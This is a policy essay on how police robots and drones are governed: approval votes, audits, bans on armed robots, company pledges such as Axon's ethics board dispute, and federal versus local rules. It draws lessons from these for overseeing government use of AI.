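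A council approves a machine based on what it can do at the time, so the approval should not automatically cover a version that can do more. New York's police instead kept robot dogs that had an arm and new sensors under a policy for cameras.

AI vendors can likewise change what a product does without changing its name. But a city gets an invoice when it buys a robot arm, while a software update may install automatically at no charge, and updates come far more often. If each update required New York's 90-day wait, a city would have to delay security fixes or ignore the rule. San Diego's council exempted whole categories of technology when its reviews fell behind, and a council that had to review every update would probably do the same.

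A more workable rule would require a new vote only when a change undermines the reasons for the original approval. A vote might be needed if a system became able to recognize faces, patrol without an operator or share data with another agency. The vendor would have to report such changes, and the contract could set a penalty for not reporting them.

Even an honest vendor may not know about every change. Joh warned that robots with AI can behave in ways their creators do not predict. The city would need to test the system on the same tasks before and after each major update, and keep the old version until the new one passed. A city can do this for a license-plate reader by counting how many plates it misreads. But no city could test everything a general-purpose AI model might do, so a city using one would have to limit it to a few tasks or rely on tests by a larger organization.

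### Auditors, legislatures and courts

An auditor can find a problem, but if the agency disagrees, someone with more power has to order the change. In New York, the council wrote into law many recommendations that the police had rejected. But the police had accepted others before the council acted, and Sacramento's police leaders asked for their own audit. An auditor needs a legislature mainly when the agency resists, and sometimes the prospect of a law may be enough.

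Courts are a poor substitute, at least for now. Isaacs and colleagues explain that qualified immunity protects officers from damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which in practice requires an earlier case with nearly identical facts. In one lawsuit, an earlier ruling against releasing a police dog on someone lying down did not help a man who was sitting with his arms raised when a dog was released on him. A new robot or AI tool will often present new facts, so its first victims may lose in court even when the harm is obvious. A legislature can partly fix this by creating a separate right to sue.

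Auditing AI would also require better access to records. New York's inspector general could learn a good deal from invoices and a safety manual. An AI auditor would need logs, test results and probably some of the vendor's documents, but New York's police still refuse to give the inspector general vendors' data policies. The Policing Project proposes that robots automatically log their operators' commands and that officials such as state attorneys general audit police regularly. It also wants vendors to be able to disable a robot when police break the law. A vendor could more easily disable AI software that runs on its own computers, but it has little reason to cut off a paying customer, and elected officials may not want it to have that power.

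### Bans on killing and limits on surveillance

San Francisco has kept its ban on lethal robots while its police drones have multiplied. One explanation is that police gave up very little by accepting the ban, and a killing by robot would be impossible to hide. Drone surveillance, by contrast, is useful every day and can expand gradually without anyone noticing.

This seems right, but the San Francisco ban has not faced a crisis in which police said they needed a lethal robot. Joh doubted that such bans would last. She wrote that the boundary between lethal and nonlethal force is unclear, since at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents where police used Tasers. She also expected American police to demand armed robots once criminals had them. Isaacs and colleagues think this demand would make sense only if a police robot could disable the criminal's robot, though they admit the demand might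 persuade people anyway.

State bills on armed robots meet opposition when they restrict more than killing. In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature unanimously approved a bill restricting armed police robots, Mintz reports, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on the grounds that police sometimes need robots for less-lethal force. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* describes such a case from the same year, in which police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he fled, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. Some people who oppose killing by robot might accept this if the alternative was a gunfight.

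The Massachusetts House of Representatives' bill *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would apparently forbid both steps. It counts chemical irritants as weapons and bars anyone from using a robot to restrain a person. Its definition of a robot covers anything that moves and works at a distance from its operator, whether it follows commands or responds to its own sensors. The bill would therefore apply to a self-driving patrol robot that AB 481 might not cover.

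Mintz and the Daily Hampshire Gazette both describe an exception that lets police use armed robots against imminent threats. The exception's text is narrower and allows weapons only "for the destruction of property" when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Police could use a robot to blow open a door but not to attack the gunman behind it, although the explosion might kill him.

The bill restricts surveillance much less than the news coverage suggests. Its warrant section applies only to robots carrying a weapon or "disrupter technology", so it doesn't cover an ordinary camera drone. The Daily Hampshire Gazette had reported that police would need a warrant to fly a drone over private property or to track someone's location. Nearly every House member supported banning armed robots, but the bill left everyday drone surveillance to existing law. Legislators had filed similar bills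 every session since 2017, and despite its support in the House, this one apparently stalled in the Senate.

For AI, the success of San Francisco's ban is most relevant to autonomous weapons. Most government uses of AI are more like surveillance, because they are frequent and often helpful, and people may not notice when they cause harm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Several controls on police robots began when people saw a robot and objected. A resident can film a robot dog in the lobby, and a supervisor can ask why the department has 17 ground robots. People can't see software working when it ranks emergency calls or searches old video, and someone whom a video search wrongly identifies may never learn that police used it.

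A city council also has much more control over a robot than over an AI model. The robot usually belongs to one department, and the council can question that department's chief. An AI model's developer, the computers it runs on and its other users may be in different states or countries. Oakland has faced a smaller version of this problem with license-plate data, where the hard question was which outside agencies could access it.

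Local reviewers may also lack the time and training. Isaacs and colleagues consider Chula Vista's drone program exceptional because police there held town halls, asked for comments on their policy and published flight data, and they doubt that smaller departments could always do as much. Reviewing AI software would take more expertise.

Other differences make AI easier to oversee. Software can record every action it takes, and a city can test it on thousands of past cases before using it, whereas nobody can rehearse a hostage-taking that many times. A vendor can also correct a serious fault for all its customers at once.

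Police drones are probably a better guide to AI than robot dogs. They are numerous, much of their flying is automated, and police keep finding new uses for them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, thought the use of force in Dallas was fairly reasonable but feared that low risk to police would make robot weapons routine. So far, only drone flights have become routine. San Francisco's record with drones is less encouraging for AI oversight than its record with lethal robots.

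### Company pledges and Axon's ethics board

A company can restrict its product everywhere at once, which no city can do. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or help others do so, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). Boston Dynamics' chief executive worried about individuals arming robots they had bought, and he called for laws to prevent it.

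The pledge has gaps. Pusic and Garon note that it does not mention other types of robot. Military Times (2022) reported that a video released that July showed a Unitree robot firing a weapon, which suggests that makers may have little control over their robots after selling them. Ghost Robotics, which was not among the six signatories, had already built a rifle-carrying robot dog for the military, according to the ACLU of South Dakota.

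Axon, which makes Tasers, had an outside ethics board to advise it on AI. In June 2022, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for a Taser-equipped drone even though the board had rejected the idea. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Barry Friedman, one of those who resigned, is a co-author of *Regulating Police Robots*, which reports that Axon has kept the idea open. By 2023 Axon had also acquired a company that sells a drone attachment producing five blasts of 165 decibels, compared with about 140 for a handgun. Like the protests against New York's robot dog, the resignations stopped the project quickly but did not prevent a return to it.

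Companies can also change their minds. EFF reported that in 2026 Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones. He wasn't talking about police, but EFF concluded that whether American police arm their drones depends more on companies' ethics than on law. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, went further, writing that no laws protect residents from armed police drones and robots. That is too strong for drones, because federal aviation law already prohibits arming them without special permission, but ground robots have no equivalent national rule.

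### National rules or local experiments

Joh makes the best case for national rules. She calls machines with AI and the capacity for force "poor candidates for highly variable local control". A person's protection from an armed robot should not depend on which city they are in. She uses body cameras to show how uneven local rules can be. Seattle put all the footage from its pilot project on YouTube, while other departments refused to release any without a court order. She proposes a national body of experts and federal grants with conditions, such as no lethal robots without specific guidelines.

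Federal grants already pay for some of this equipment, including most of Seattle's robot dog, so attaching conditions to the grants would be practical. But those conditions would not have applied to the robot dog that private donors gave Los Angeles, or to the ones New York bought with forfeited money.

One argument for local experiments is that nobody knew in 2016 what a good national rule would require. Oakland's committee discovered that a live round would fit in a bomb-disposal tool, and the New York case showed how police could hide a robot dog in a policy on cameras. A national law written before these disputes might have missed both problems. Cities can also act without waiting for Congress. But most cities will never run such an experiment, and Oakland's rule does not protect their residents.

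State law can combine the two approaches. Isaacs and colleagues worry that requiring approval from both a state and a city would be too slow. They suggest state rules that leave some choices to cities, such as where police send robots. California's AB 481 shows that a state can at least make hundreds of local bodies vote, even if many of the resulting reports are poor.

Joh wanted binding federal standards for police, but recent federal proposals have mostly aimed to remove state and local rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the provision. That December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.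 The department created a task force for this in January 2026. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and this one told the drafters to leave alone state rules on the government's own use of AI. Laws on police robots would therefore probably be safer from being overridden than laws on private patrol robots, which already face fewer controls.

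Local voters have recently used their power over data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. On November 3, 2026, they sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported. Like a sidewalk permit, a local vote can keep a machine off a particular site, but it does not control what an AI model does, and the developer may build in another town.

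Autonomous weapons raise the opposite problem, because one country's ban does not bind its enemies. On November 21, 2026, governments at a United Nations conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have not decided whether to make them binding. The talks concern weapons of war, so even a binding agreement might leave a city's police free to arm a robot.
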